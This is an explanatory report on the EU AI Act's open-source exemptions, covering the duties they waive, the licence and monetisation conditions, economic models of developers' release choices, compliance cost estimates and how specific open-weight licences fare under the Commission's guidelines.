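# How the Conditions on Open-Source AI Exemptions Affect Release Structures and Safety Investment

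## What open-source exemptions waive and what they ask in return

An open-source exemption excuses openly released software or AI models from legal duties that would otherwise apply. To qualify, a developer may have to use a certain kind of licence, publish certain files, charge nothing for the model, or keep it below a set level of capability. A developer that wants the exemption may change its licence, legal form, hosting or funding to get it. There is much less evidence on whether these changes lead developers to do more or less safety work on the models they release. The main example for AI models is the European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which entered into force on 1 August 2024.

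### Open weights

A modern AI model consists of a fairly short program and a very large file of numbers called parameters. Most parameters are weights, which set how strongly one part of the network influences another. Training is the long computation that finds good values for the parameters. Almost everything the finished model can do depends on those values, so anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model without the developer's help or knowledge.

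Companies that sell access to a closed model keep its weights on their own servers and answer requests over the internet. Developers of open-weight models let anyone download the weights, but they may withhold the training data, training code and test records, and their licence may forbid some uses. In a fully open release, the developer also publishes the data and code so that outsiders can retrace how the model was made. The OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI, a research non-profit in Seattle, are an example. The AI Act's category lies somewhere between open-weight and fully open releases. Its "free and open-source licence" must let anyone access, use, modify and redistribute the model, but the provider need not publish the training data.

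Publishing a model's weights is permanent in practice. A developer can delete its download page or put a stricter licence on the next version, but other people keep the copies they have, and an update reaches those copies only if their holders install it. If a hosted model turns out to help with writing malware, the developer can add a filter or close the offending account the same day. It cannot do either for copies that other people run themselves. Users can also train a downloaded model further on a small set of new examples (fine-tuning), which can weaken or remove the refusals that the developer trained into it. The developer therefore has to do much of its safety work on an open-weight model before release.

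### The exemption for AI systems

The Act has separate rules for models and systems. According to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a model is a component that needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system. For example, the weights behind a chatbot are a model, and they become part of a system when a chat interface is added.

The exemption for AI systems is broadly worded but has little effect. Article 2(12), which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces on its page *Article 2*, exempts systems released under free and open-source licences from the Act unless they are high-risk (such as a system for border control), banned under Article 5, or covered by Article 50. Article 50 requires chatbot providers to tell people they are talking to a machine and requires labels on deepfakes.

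Those exceptions cover nearly all of the Act's rules on systems. The European Commission describes the remaining systems as unregulated, and estimated while preparing the proposal that they would make up 85% of the total. An open-source licence therefore removes few duties from a system. The clearest one it can still remove is the general duty on AI literacy, which requires providers and organisations using AI to take measures to support their staff's understanding of it.

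### The three duties that a model provider can escape

The exemption for general-purpose AI models is more substantial. These models can perform a wide range of tasks and go into many different products. In its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission, which enforces this part of the Act, uses a rule of thumb. It treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Training a one-billion-parameter model on a large amount of data takes roughly that much computation. A model that can only transcribe speech falls outside the definition even if its training took ten times as much.

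The Commission settled on 10^23 after its public consultation. Its earlier examples had included several smaller models that academic groups and research non-profits had trained only for research, and it judged these unrepresentative of what the Act should cover. Many small open releases therefore need no exemption.

The duties fall on the provider, meaning whoever develops the model or has it developed and places it on the EU market under its own name. Offering a download counts as placing it on the market. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model becomes a provider only in exceptional cases. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on the guidelines sets the threshold at one-third of the computation that went into the original model. Even then, the company has to document only its own changes.

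| Duty | Ordinary model without the exemption | Open model that qualifies | Systemic-risk model, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for companies building on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Authorised representative, for providers outside the EU | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
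| Risk assessment and mitigation, incident reporting, cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

Technical documentation is the waived duty that bears most directly on safety. Under paragraph 1(a) of the European Commission's *Article 53* page, which gives the consolidated legal text as at 27 July 2026, a provider must describe the model, "including its training and testing process and the results of its evaluation", and keep the description up to date. The provider must give this documentation to the AI Office (the Commission department that supervises these models) or to national authorities if they ask for it. The European Commission says the documentation includes the model's architecture, the data for training, testing and validation, the computing resources and the energy consumption.

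Paragraph 1(b) requires the provider to give companies that build products on the model enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations and to meet their own duties under the Act. This includes the tasks the model is meant for, the acceptable-use policy, what the model needs to run inside another product, and where the training data came from. The provider must offer this information without being asked, but has to hand over the technical file only on request. A company that builds on an exempt model has to rely on whatever the provider chose to publish and on its own tests.

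The third duty applies only to providers outside the EU, which must appoint an authorised representative inside it before placing a model on the market. The role is more than a postal address. Article 54, in the copy kept online by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, requires the representative to:

- verify that the provider has drawn up the technical documentation and met its other obligations;
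- keep a copy for authorities for ten years after the model goes on the market;
- supply information and cooperate when the AI Office makes a reasoned request;
- end the mandate if it has reason to think the provider is breaking the Act, and tell the AI Office why.

A provider that qualifies under Article 54(6) is exempt from all of these requirements. This saves the provider money, but it leaves the AI Office without a party inside the EU that is legally required to check on the provider.

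### What remains, and the lawmakers' reasons

Every provider of a general-purpose model, open or not, must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including identifying and respecting rights holders' opt-outs from text and data mining. The provider must also publish a sufficiently detailed summary of its training content, using the AI Office's template, and cooperate with the Commission and national authorities as necessary.

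Publishing the weights under a free licence does not exempt providers of systemic-risk models from any of their duties under the Act. The Act treats these models as among the most capable, and presumes that a model is one of them if its training took at least 10^25 operations. Besides meeting the ordinary duties, their providers must notify the Commission, evaluate the model (including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its infrastructure against theft and misuse.

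One reason for the exemption, according to the European Commission, is that open-source models support research and innovation. Linux Foundation Europe's guide *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* welcomes the exemptions for the same reason but warns that they "are not blank cheques".

The other reason is transparency. If the public can already inspect a model, a private file about it adds less. Lawmakers give this reasoning in Recital 104, one of the explanatory passages that precede the Act's articles (the European Commission's *Recital 104* page has the full text). They add that a free licence "does not necessarily reveal substantial information on the data set", or on how the developer complied with copyright law, so developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a training summary. They also do not consider transparency a sufficient reason to exempt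 a model that presents systemic risk.

The transparency argument supports some of the exemption's waivers well, but it is weaker for the developer's own test results. Anyone can read the architecture from a published model, and outside researchers can run tests on it that they could never run on a closed one. But the weights do not show which dangerous abilities the developer looked for, what it found, or which known problems it left unfixed, and Article 53(2) does not list evaluation results among what a provider must publish. Lawmakers saw a similar gap for training data and kept two duties to fill it, but they kept no equivalent duty for testing.

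### The conditions

To qualify, a provider of a model without systemic risk has to meet three conditions.

- **Licence.** It must allow access, use, modification and distribution of the model.
- **No monetisation.** The provider may not charge for the model, directly or indirectly.
- **Public information.** The parameters, including the weights, must be publicly available, along with information on the architecture and on how to use the model.

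Articles 53(2) and 54(6) set conditions on the licence and on public information, but not on monetisation. The ban on monetisation comes from the Act's recitals, and the European Commission explains it in its guidelines. The Commission acknowledges there that the guidelines do not bind providers and that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, and it is the only enforcer for general-purpose models. A provider that reads the conditions more generously than the Commission does is therefore relying on winning in court.

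### Enforcement, and what changed in 2026

The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not fine anyone for breaking them until its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, according to the timeline in its *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

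According to the European Commission's *Article 101* page, the Commission may fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for an intentional or negligent breach. It may impose the same fine if a provider refuses a request for documents, supplies misleading information, fails to carry out measures the Commission has requested, or denies it access to the model for an evaluation. The €15 million ceiling applies to providers with a turnover below €500 million. A fine of that size could exceed the whole budget of a small company or a research non-profit, although the Commission must keep each fine proportionate.

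A provider that wrongly believes itself exempt will probably have skipped all the waived duties. Its own users are the most likely to notice. A company that needs documentation for its own compliance and gets none has a reason to ask whether the model meets the Act's definition of free and open-source. Since 31 July 2026, the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) has given companies that build on a model a form for reporting breaches of Articles 53 to 55, though they cannot report anonymously.

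The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, did not change the open-source exemptions for systems and general-purpose models. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Future of Life Institute's reproduction of the full text, contains no amendment to Article 2(12), 53, 54 or 101. *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the law firm Orrick's summary of the eight main changes, does not mention open-source exemptions. The best-known change, the delay of most high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, applies to systems rather than general-purpose models.

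Some smaller amendments do affect open developers. Article 25(4) requires anyone who supplies a component for a high-risk system to agree in writing with the system's provider on what information and technical help they will give. The Omnibus restated that paragraph to include AI models among the things supplied, and added a fine for breaching it. Suppliers of free and open-source tools and components are still exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not, however open the licence. The Omnibus also lowered the cap on several of the Act's other fines for mid-sized companies, which now face the smaller of the two ceilings, but Article 101 has no such rule for model providers.

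### Safety effort and the waived duties

Safety work on a released model has four parts: testing before release, safeguards built into the weights, documentation of results, and monitoring and response after release. The exemption affects some of these much more than others.

The exemption directly affects documentation, since both of the waived information duties concern it. Without those duties, a provider decides for itself what to write down about its tests and whom to show. Many developers publish a report with their models anyway, but Article 53 does not require providers of qualifying models to produce one that covers test results.

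Any effect the exemption has on testing is indirect. For models without systemic risk, Article 53 requires providers to document their testing process and evaluation results, but it does not prescribe any particular safety test. Some providers may test more because they would otherwise have little to show the AI Office. If so, the exemption removes that incentive. This is an inference from the wording of the rule, and nobody has measured the effect.

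None of the waived duties requires safeguards in the weights, but a newer rule gives developers a reason to add them. Since 2 December 2026, under the Omnibus, Article 5 has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems built for that purpose, as well as systems where such output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible and the provider has not taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent it. The recital on the ban mentions data cleaning and refusal training as possible measures, and a developer can apply both before publishing any weights.

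An open-source licence is no defence against the Article 5 ban, because the exemption in Article 2(12) does not cover systems that fall under Article 5. The recital makes some allowance for openness, because what counts as a reasonable correction when users get round a safeguard depends partly on how the provider released the system, "such as open-source releases". The ban applies to systems, though, so a developer that publishes weights without an interface may argue that it has not released one.

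The Act's heaviest monitoring and response duty is incident reporting, which applies only to providers of systemic-risk models. An ordinary provider without the exemption must still keep its documentation up to date, which gives it some reason to record problems found after release. If it is based outside the EU, it must also have a representative there whom the AI Office can question. A provider that qualifies for the exemption has neither obligation. It must still cooperate with the Commission, but the AI Office may have trouble finding anyone to ask if the provider is a small team abroad that has moved on to other work.

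## When an exemption is worth qualifying for

A developer that qualifies for an open-source exemption saves the cost of the duties it no longer has to meet, but it loses control over who uses the model and for what. It also gives up revenue, since it can hardly charge for a model that anyone may copy. Economists have analyzed this trade-off in some detail. The amounts are much less certain, because most published estimates of the AI Act's costs cover duties that the exemption does not remove.

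### A game between two companies

Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025) treat the choice as a game in their preprint, *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*. The formulas below come from that preprint. NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, published the paper the same year as *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*.

The game is between a developer, which builds a general-purpose model, and a specialist, which fine-tunes it for a particular market. First, a regulator announces how open a model must be to earn an exemption. The two companies then bargain over how to split revenue. Next, the developer decides how open to make the model, and finally the specialist decides whether to adopt it and how much to improve it.

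| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ω | How open the developer makes the model, from just above 0 (closed) to 1 (everything public, no restrictions on use); exactly 0 means no release |
| θ | The openness needed for the exemption |
| p | What the developer pays if ω is below θ |
| δ | The developer's share of the revenue from a closed model |
| ε | The reputational gain from a fully open model, per unit of performance |
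| c | The cost of running the model, per unit of performance |
| α0, α1 | The model's performance before and after fine-tuning |

In the game, p is the cost of complying with the rules for closed models, though Qiu and colleagues call it a penalty. Under the AI Act, p would be the cost of complying with the three duties that the exemption waives.

Revenue equals final performance, α1. The developer's payoff is:

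(εω + δ(1 − ω))α1 − α0ω − cα1(1 − ω) − p

The last term applies only when ω is below θ. As the developer opens the model, it trades its share of revenue for reputation. It also pays a release cost, α0ω, which covers documentation and managing the safety risks of an open model, but it saves on hosting because users run the model themselves.

To find the point at which the developer is indifferent, compare a closed model with one that just meets the threshold. With ω close to 0, the payoff is δα1 − cα1 − p. With ω equal to θ, it is (εθ + δ(1 − θ))α1 − α0θ − cα1(1 − θ). Setting the two equal and cancelling what appears on both sides gives:

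p = θ(δ + α0/α1 − ε − c)α1

The right-hand side is the net cost of opening the model as far as θ. It is the revenue given up (δα1) plus the release cost (α0), minus the reputation gained (εα1) and the hosting saved (cα1), all scaled by how far the developer has to open the model. The developer does better to qualify if the duties cost more than this, and to stay closed and comply if they cost less.

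### A worked example

Suppose α0 = α1 = 1, δ = 0.5, ε = 0.15 and c = 0.01. The bracket is then 1.34, so qualifying beats staying closed only if p exceeds about 0.80 at θ = 0.6, or about 1.21 at θ = 0.9.

But even the better of the two options can lose money. At θ = 0.6 and p = 0.80, the developer loses about 0.31 either way, so it would not release the model. It earns 0.49 from a closed model with no duties, so as p rises it keeps the model closed until p reaches 0.49, then leaves the market without ever qualifying for the exemption. With these numbers, an open release breaks even only if θ is below about 0.37. At θ = 0.3, the developer switches to an open release when p passes about 0.40, where it earns about 0.09 from either option.

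The result depends heavily on the release cost, which in this example is twice the lost revenue. Qiu and colleagues assume that this cost grows one for one with the model's performance. If opening the model cost a tenth as much, the developer would qualify at θ = 0.6 once p passed about 0.26, and would make a profit of about 0.23. Uploading the weights costs little, so the higher release cost makes sense only for a developer that does a lot of documentation and safety work before an open release.

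The derivation also uses a single α1 for both options, although in the same game the specialist improves an open model more than a closed one. Accounting for this difference lowers the switching point at θ = 0.3 from 0.40 to about 0.36. At θ = 0.6, the open release still loses money.

### Who gains and who loses

The rule can leave both the developer and the specialist better off when the model is weak. Qiu and colleagues give an example with α0 = 0.1, c = 0.05 and ε = 0.1. Without regulation, the developer keeps the model closed, the specialist barely improves it, and each earns about 0.048. With a threshold of 0.6 and a penalty of 0.05, the developer opens the model to 0.6 and the specialist raises its performance to 0.27. The developer earns 0.058 and the specialist earns 0.109.

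The companies do not reach this outcome by themselves because the specialist cannot trust the developer to open the model. In the better outcome, the specialist agrees to a δ of 0.97, which leaves the developer with a large share of whatever revenue it can still collect. Without a penalty, a developer with that contract would close the model and earn 0.092, leaving the specialist almost nothing. The penalty cuts the payoff from closing to 0.042, so the specialist can offer the generous split and expect the developer to open the model.

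With a stronger model (α0 = 1), the developer and the specialist each earn about 0.49 without regulation. If the developer meets a higher threshold, the specialist improves the model more and earns more, while the developer loses revenue. Qiu and colleagues compare this to Meta, which gave up licensing revenue on its open-weight Llama models while outside teams built derivatives such as Vicuna and Alpaca.

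The worst case is an openness threshold so demanding that the developer would rather keep the model closed and pay the penalty p than meet it. If both the threshold and the penalty are very high, the developer withdraws, which under the AI Act would mean keeping the model off the EU market.

The documents that a closed provider must produce under the AI Act are of some use to authorities and to companies that build on its model. Qiu and colleagues leave this value out of their game and describe paying p without any gain in openness as a deadweight loss, so they overstate the harm when developers choose to comply.

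### Why strong models tend to stay closed

If the specialist adds nothing, the indifference point is θα0(1 + δ − ε − c), which rises in proportion to the model's performance. In the example with θ = 0.3, the penalty at which the developer is indifferent would be about 2.0 for a model five times as strong, instead of 0.40. The cost of writing technical documentation does not grow nearly that fast. A strong model also sells well without a specialist's improvements, so its developer has less to gain from letting others work on it. For a weak model, fine-tuning can add more performance than the developer put in, and openness makes fine-tuning cheaper.

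Real releases roughly fit this pattern. Qiu and colleagues compare models' scores on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, with the share of their components that the developers kept closed. Pythia, a fully open research model, scored 893 with nothing closed. Llama 3 scored 1,269 with 80% closed, and Google's Gemini scored 1,380 with 92% closed. The fit is loose, since GPT-4 was slightly more closed than Llama 3 but scored slightly lower. Commercial value probably explains the pattern. The exemption cannot explain it, because all these models came out before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models applied.

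The exemption does not cover systemic-risk models, so for them p appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out. A company may still publish such a model to win users or weaken a competitor.

### What one number for openness leaves out

The single scale for openness is the game's biggest simplification. Real developers choose a licence, a price and a set of files to publish, and they can be generous on one and strict on another. The AI Act's conditions are also separate from one another, so a provider that publishes everything but forbids some uses in its licence might score 0.9 on the scale of Qiu and colleagues and still fail to qualify. It might then qualify by changing one clause, which costs far less than moving a long way up a scale.

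Safety appears in the game only as part of the release cost. The developer cannot choose how much to test, so the game cannot be used to predict how an exemption affects safety effort, though *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) describes a related game in which companies do choose a level of safety. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that a regulator would have to weigh safety risks separately. They also leave out rival developers, and competition can change the answer substantially.

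### Rivals and partial openness

*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds a competing developer. An established developer sells access to its model to a deployer, a company that builds an application on it. In a second period, the competitor offers its own model, and the deployer can switch. The established developer takes this possible switch into account when it chooses its price and openness.

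Openness in the first period makes the model easier to adapt, so the deployer uses it more and pays more in fees. Openness also makes the rival's model easier to adopt later, because the deployer can reuse public tools and knowledge. Experience discourages switching, because the more the deployer has used one model, the easier it finds further work on that model. Xu and colleagues call this the data flywheel and measure its strength with a number, k. The deployer stays with the developer only if k multiplied by the deployer's first-period effort is at least as large as the developer's openness.

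One might expect a developer with more loyal customers to be more open, but the relationship is not so simple. In the numerical example that Xu and colleagues use for their charts, openness can range from 0 to 1.5, and their formulas give these results:

- **Weak flywheel (k up to about 0.19).** The developer cannot keep the customer at a reasonable price. It opens the model fully, charges a high fee while it can, and lets the customer go. Xu and colleagues call this "Harvest".
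- **Middling flywheel (k from about 0.19 to 0.24).** Keeping the customer now pays, but only if the rival learns little. The developer cuts openness from 1.5 to about 0.32 and still charges the high fee. This is "Defend".
- **Strong flywheel (k above about 0.24).** The developer lowers its fee to encourage use. The customer's experience then ties it to the model closely enough for the developer to raise openness to about 1.14, and this is "Dominate".

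Partial openness therefore has different causes in the two games. In Qiu and colleagues' game, the developer chooses it when the model is too weak to sell without a specialist's help. In Xu and colleagues' game, a developer chooses it because any further openness would lose it a customer. If an exemption requires even slightly more openness than that developer had chosen, it loses all its second-period revenue from that customer, and the savings from avoided duties would have to cover that loss as well. Qiu and colleagues' formula leaves out this loss.

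*Economic Incentives of Open Source Foundation Models* notes that the owner of an open model can learn from how outside developers use it and apply that knowledge to its next model. A developer that expects to learn a lot this way may release openly even without an exemption.

In Xu and colleagues' model, a regulator's requirement of full openness changes nothing for a developer that was already fully open, and it raises total welfare when the developer had been defending its position. The requirement can backfire when the flywheel is strong, because a developer that can no longer keep the customer has no reason to keep its fee low. It charges the high fee, and the customer may then invest less in its application. The October 2025 version of the paper presented this "openness trap" as a general problem for developers with a strong flywheel, but the current version limits it considerably.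 In the numerical example, the trap appears only when k is between about 0.257 and 0.267, the top of the range analysed. It can disappear if public releases help the rival less, or if the customer's experience carries over to other models.

An exemption is less strict than such a requirement, because a developer that finds the terms too burdensome can stay closed and comply with the duties the exemption would waive. An exemption could still produce a mild form of the trap if those duties were burdensome enough to push developers into full openness.

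### What compliance costs

Two figures, €400,000 per company and 17% of development spending, have dominated the debate about the AI Act's costs. Both originate in a study that CEPS, a Brussels think tank, carried out with two consultancies in 2020 to support the European Commission's impact assessment. DataGuidance, a legal research service, summarises the study's estimate as about €30,000 a year for an average AI product, or roughly 17% of the investment in it. That sum covers work on training data, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, accuracy and robustness.

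Drawing on the figures, the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wrote in 2021 that the Act would add 17% to all AI spending and cost the European economy more than €30 billion by 2025. It also warned that a small business could face costs of up to €400,000 for one high-risk product.

CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021), written by the study's researchers, disputes both claims. The 17% applies only to high-risk systems, which they assumed would make up 10% of all AI systems, and only to a company that doesn't already meet any of the requirements. The €400,000 figure was not theirs. They had estimated that a new quality management system, a set of documented procedures for keeping a product up to standard, would cost between €193,000 and €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain. They suggested that the Center for Data Innovation had probably added the maintenance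 cost to the top of the setup range.

According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Ben Mueller, who wrote the Center for Data Innovation's paper, defended the number by saying it included quality management. Commission staff replied that they had left this out of the impact assessment because most companies making AI systems already had such procedures. The figure was originally an upper limit, but Axel Voss (2022), a German member of the European Parliament, later gave it as a minimum, saying that setting up a quality management system had a one-off cost of "at least €400,000".

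Both figures apply to high-risk systems under the Commission's original proposal, so they don't measure what a developer saves by qualifying for the general-purpose model exemption. Article 53 does not require providers of ordinary general-purpose models to have a quality management system, whether or not they are exempt. Providers of high-risk systems must have one even if they release the system under an open licence.

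One estimate does concern general-purpose models. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), from a non-profit that wanted stricter rules, put compliance at between 0.07% and 1.34% of the investment needed to build a model. The highest percentage is for the smallest model considered, one trained with 10^24 operations at a total investment of about €61 million:

| Item | Estimated cost |
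|---|---|
| Internal evaluations | €362,500 |
| External evaluations | €101,162 |
| Technical documentation and quality management | €360,000 |

The Future Society included chip purchases in the investment when it calculated these percentages. A developer that rents computing power spends less on each model, so compliance would take up a larger share of its budget. On the other hand, the estimate assumes San Francisco salaries and five people working full-time for three months on internal evaluations.

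A bigger problem is that The Future Society estimated the cost of complying with the European Parliament's draft, which was stricter than the final Act. The draft required risk assessment, independent experts and quality management, with no exemption for open-source models. The final Act does not require these of ordinary providers. Of the €360,000 in the last row, €330,000 is the 2020 study's figure for a quality management system again. That leaves €20,000 to €30,000 for technical documentation, and even this figure originally referred to high-risk systems.

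The saving from the exemption may therefore be closer to tens of thousands of euros than to hundreds of thousands, plus the fee for an authorised representative, which none of these estimates includes. Documentation for a large general-purpose model may well cost more than for a single high-risk product, and keeping it up to date adds to the cost. Apart from the saving, a developer may also value the exemption because it does not have to prepare a file that authorities can demand and cannot be fined over the duties it is exempt from.

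In the worked example with θ = 0.3, the developer opens its model when the duties cost more than about 40% of the two companies' combined revenue. If the exemption saves €30,000, that revenue must be below about €75,000. Even a saving of €360,000 would raise the limit only to about €900,000. With the lower release cost, the €75,000 limit rises to about €230,000. The inputs are invented, but no reasonable change to them produces a case where a company gives up millions in model revenue to avoid this paperwork. The exemption is much more likely to matter to research groups, small companies and firms that had other reasons to release a model free of charge.

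### How companies respond to thresholds elsewhere

Research on other regulations shows that even modest costs can change how companies organise themselves. In France, many labour laws, such as the requirements to set up a works council and a profit-sharing scheme, start to apply when a firm reaches 50 employees. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) studied French firms between 1995 and 2007 and found far more of them just below 50 employees than just above. The rules are the most plausible cause of such a sharp break, because little else about a firm changes between 49 employees and 50. The paper estimated that the laws cost firms about as much as a 2.3% tax on labour.

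A cost of that size changed firms' behaviour because many of them could avoid it cheaply. A firm with 49 employees gives up only the profit from hiring one more. A company that sells access to a closed model would have to give up most of its income from the model, so the French result is weak evidence of how it would behave. The result is more relevant to developers that already publish their weights for free and miss the exemption because of a licence clause or a small fee. Saving €30,000 could be enough reason for them to change the clause or drop the fee.

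Companies also respond by changing their legal form. Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins found in 1990 that the number of small companies had grown sharply in hazardous American industries where firms faced liability for harm. One explanation is that larger firms moved dangerous work into small ones, which had too few assets to pay large damages. This evidence is harder to interpret than the French evidence, since the number of small companies in an industry can grow for many reasons. But it bears more directly on safety, because a small company that cannot pay for the harm it causes has less reason to prevent it.

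## Licence conditions and how developers rewrite their terms

The European Commission explains in its guidelines which licence clauses a provider may keep without losing the exemption, and several well-known open-weight licences include clauses that disqualify them. Developers would lose little by deleting some of these clauses, but they wrote others to earn money or keep a competitor out.

### The four rights

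If a licence withholds any one of the four rights (access, use, modification and distribution), the provider loses the whole exemption.

Access means anyone interested can obtain the model without payment or other restrictions. The provider may verify who its users are for safety or security reasons, provided it does not unfairly discriminate between them, for example by country of origin. Use means the provider will not charge people to use the model or rely on its intellectual property to restrict what they do with it. It may still require credit, and it may require anyone who distributes the model or a derivative to use the same or comparable terms (copyleft).

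Modification means anyone may alter the model, again without payment. Distribution means users may pass on the model, altered or not, under limited conditions such as keeping the copyright notice. A licence still counts as open source if it lets people release their modified versions under closed, proprietary terms, according to the law firm Slaughter and May's *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you?* A company could therefore fine-tune an exempt model and sell the result as a closed product.

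The European Commission gives four examples of terms that disqualify a licence:

- a limit to non-commercial or research use;
- a ban on distributing the model or its components;
- a restriction that starts above a certain number of users, such as a duty to obtain another licence;
- a duty to obtain a separate commercial licence for specific uses.

A licence that is free for academics and paid for companies also breaks the separate ban on monetisation.

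### Six licences under the test

| Licence | Main condition | Does it pass? |
|---|---|---|
| MIT (DeepSeek V4-Pro) | Keep the copyright notice and licence text | Yes |
| Llama 4 Community License (Meta) | Companies with over 700 million monthly users need Meta's permission; no rights for people and companies based in the EU | No |
| Modified MIT (Moonshot's Kimi K2) | Very large products must display the name "Kimi K2" | Probably |
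| Kimi K3 licence (Moonshot) | Larger companies that sell access to models need a separate agreement | No |
| MiniMax M2.7 licence | No commercial use without written permission | No |
| MiniMax H3 licence | No rights in the US, the EU, the UK or South Korea | No |

The MIT License is a short permissive licence that programmers have used since the 1980s. It passes on every right, as does Apache 2.0, a longer permissive licence that also covers patents.

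Meta's Llama 4 licence, from April 2025, fails the Commission's test because of its threshold of 700 million monthly users. Only a handful of companies have that many, but under the test it does not matter how few companies a threshold affects. The EU exclusion is in the acceptable-use policy that comes with the licence. It covers multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, and so applies to every Llama 4 model. Europeans may still use products that other companies build on these models.

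Kimi K2's licence probably qualifies, but it is a hard case. In 2025, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI added one paragraph to the MIT text. *Moonshot AI Modified MIT 2025*, an entry in the ScanCode LicenseDB licence catalogue, reproduces the addition in full. It requires any commercial product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, to prominently display the name "Kimi K2". Tying this requirement to scale counts against the licence. However, the guidelines allow licences to require credit, and nobody needs Moonshot's permission to use K2, however large they grow. The Commission could still decide that a name on the user interface goes further than ordinary attribution.

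The answer matters for K2 because it appears small enough for the exemption. The model uses 32 billion of its parameters at a time, and Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens (pieces of text). At the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per token, training took about 3 × 10^24 operations, less than a third of the systemic-risk threshold.

Moonshot went further with Kimi K3 in July 2026. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, quotes the new clause on "Model as a Service" businesses, which sell others access to a running model. Such a company must sign an agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if it and its affiliates have total revenue above $20 million over any 12 consecutive months. K3 fails the test because the clause combines a scale threshold with a separate commercial licence.

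The Commission names non-commercial limits, like the one in MiniMax M2.7's licence, as disqualifying. Zhipu's first ChatGLM-6B licence, an older example, was even narrower and allowed only non-commercial research.

### Leaving out the EU

MiniMax, another Chinese developer, gave different reasons for excluding some countries from its video model H3. According to the Chinese business site Huxiu's *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了* (2026), MiniMax's head of developer relations attributed the US exclusion to a copyright lawsuit by Hollywood studios. The company said it had excluded the EU, the UK and South Korea mainly because their regulations were still changing. Organisations there can apply for permission if they promise to take compliance measures. In 2024, Meta similarly told the news site Axios that it would withhold multimodal Llama models from the EU because the regulatory environment was unpredictable.

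A licence that excludes the EU does not qualify for the exemption, but a developer that stays off the EU market does not need it. The European Commission accepts that a developer can stay off that market by clearly ruling out distribution and use in the EU, including as part of other companies' products. If another company builds the model into a system and sells that system in the EU anyway, that company becomes the model's provider. It would have to document training and testing it did not carry out, and the original developer would have no duty under the Act to help.

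Neither company gave the AI Act's model duties as its reason. In Meta's case, data protection law is at least as plausible a cause, because Meta was then in dispute with European regulators over training on users' posts.

### When the licence makes no difference

Constantin (2026) pointed out in September, in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, that no licence can exempt a systemic-risk model. At the time, Meta would not say whether it would publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.3. The following month it published a related model, Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters and uses 42 billion at a time, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). A model of that size reaches 10^25 operations after training on about 40 trillion tokens, which is within the range of recent training runs.

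The exemption is more useful for smaller models. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B could train on about 60 trillion tokens before reaching the threshold. Alibaba publishes it under Apache 2.0, while its largest model, Qwen3.8-Max, has a restrictive licence. This split would make sense if Alibaba wanted the exemption where it was available, but it also has a commercial explanation, since small free models attract developers and competitors would most like to sell Alibaba's largest model.

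### Why developers changed their terms

In the past few years, developers have moved both towards and away from permissive licences, sometimes within the same company. They have cited adoption and revenue as their reasons.

DeepSeek released its V3 model under its own licence, which listed forbidden uses, but chose MIT for the R1 model that followed. Explaining the switch in January 2025, the company said that a non-standard licence could make it harder for developers to understand their rights. Zhipu took longer to adopt MIT. It released ChatGLM-6B for research only, then allowed free commercial use for companies that registered, and has used MIT for its main open models since GLM-4.5. Huxiu links this to Zhipu's sales strategy, in which a free licence brings in users and the company earns its money from installations on customers' premises and from paid access.

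Alibaba has changed direction twice. In 2023 it required companies to apply for permission to use Qwen in products with over 100 million monthly users, and it later put many of its models under Apache 2.0 to win developers. In 2026 it restricted Qwen3.8-Max, requiring companies with revenue above $50 million to get a separate agreement if they sell access to the model or use it in an "AI Work Assistant", Alibaba's term for coding and office tools. The licence lists Alibaba's own Qoder and QwenWork as examples, while translation and shopping apps fall outside the category. The experimental Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, released in August, has no revenue threshold, so even small companies need permission for these uses.

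MiniMax loosened its terms two months after releasing M2.7 under a non-commercial licence. The licence for M3 lets companies with up to $20 million in annual revenue from the product use the model commercially if they display its name and send a one-off notice. Some users thanked MiniMax for listening to complaints about M2.7. The M3 licence still fails the Commission's test because companies above the threshold need permission.

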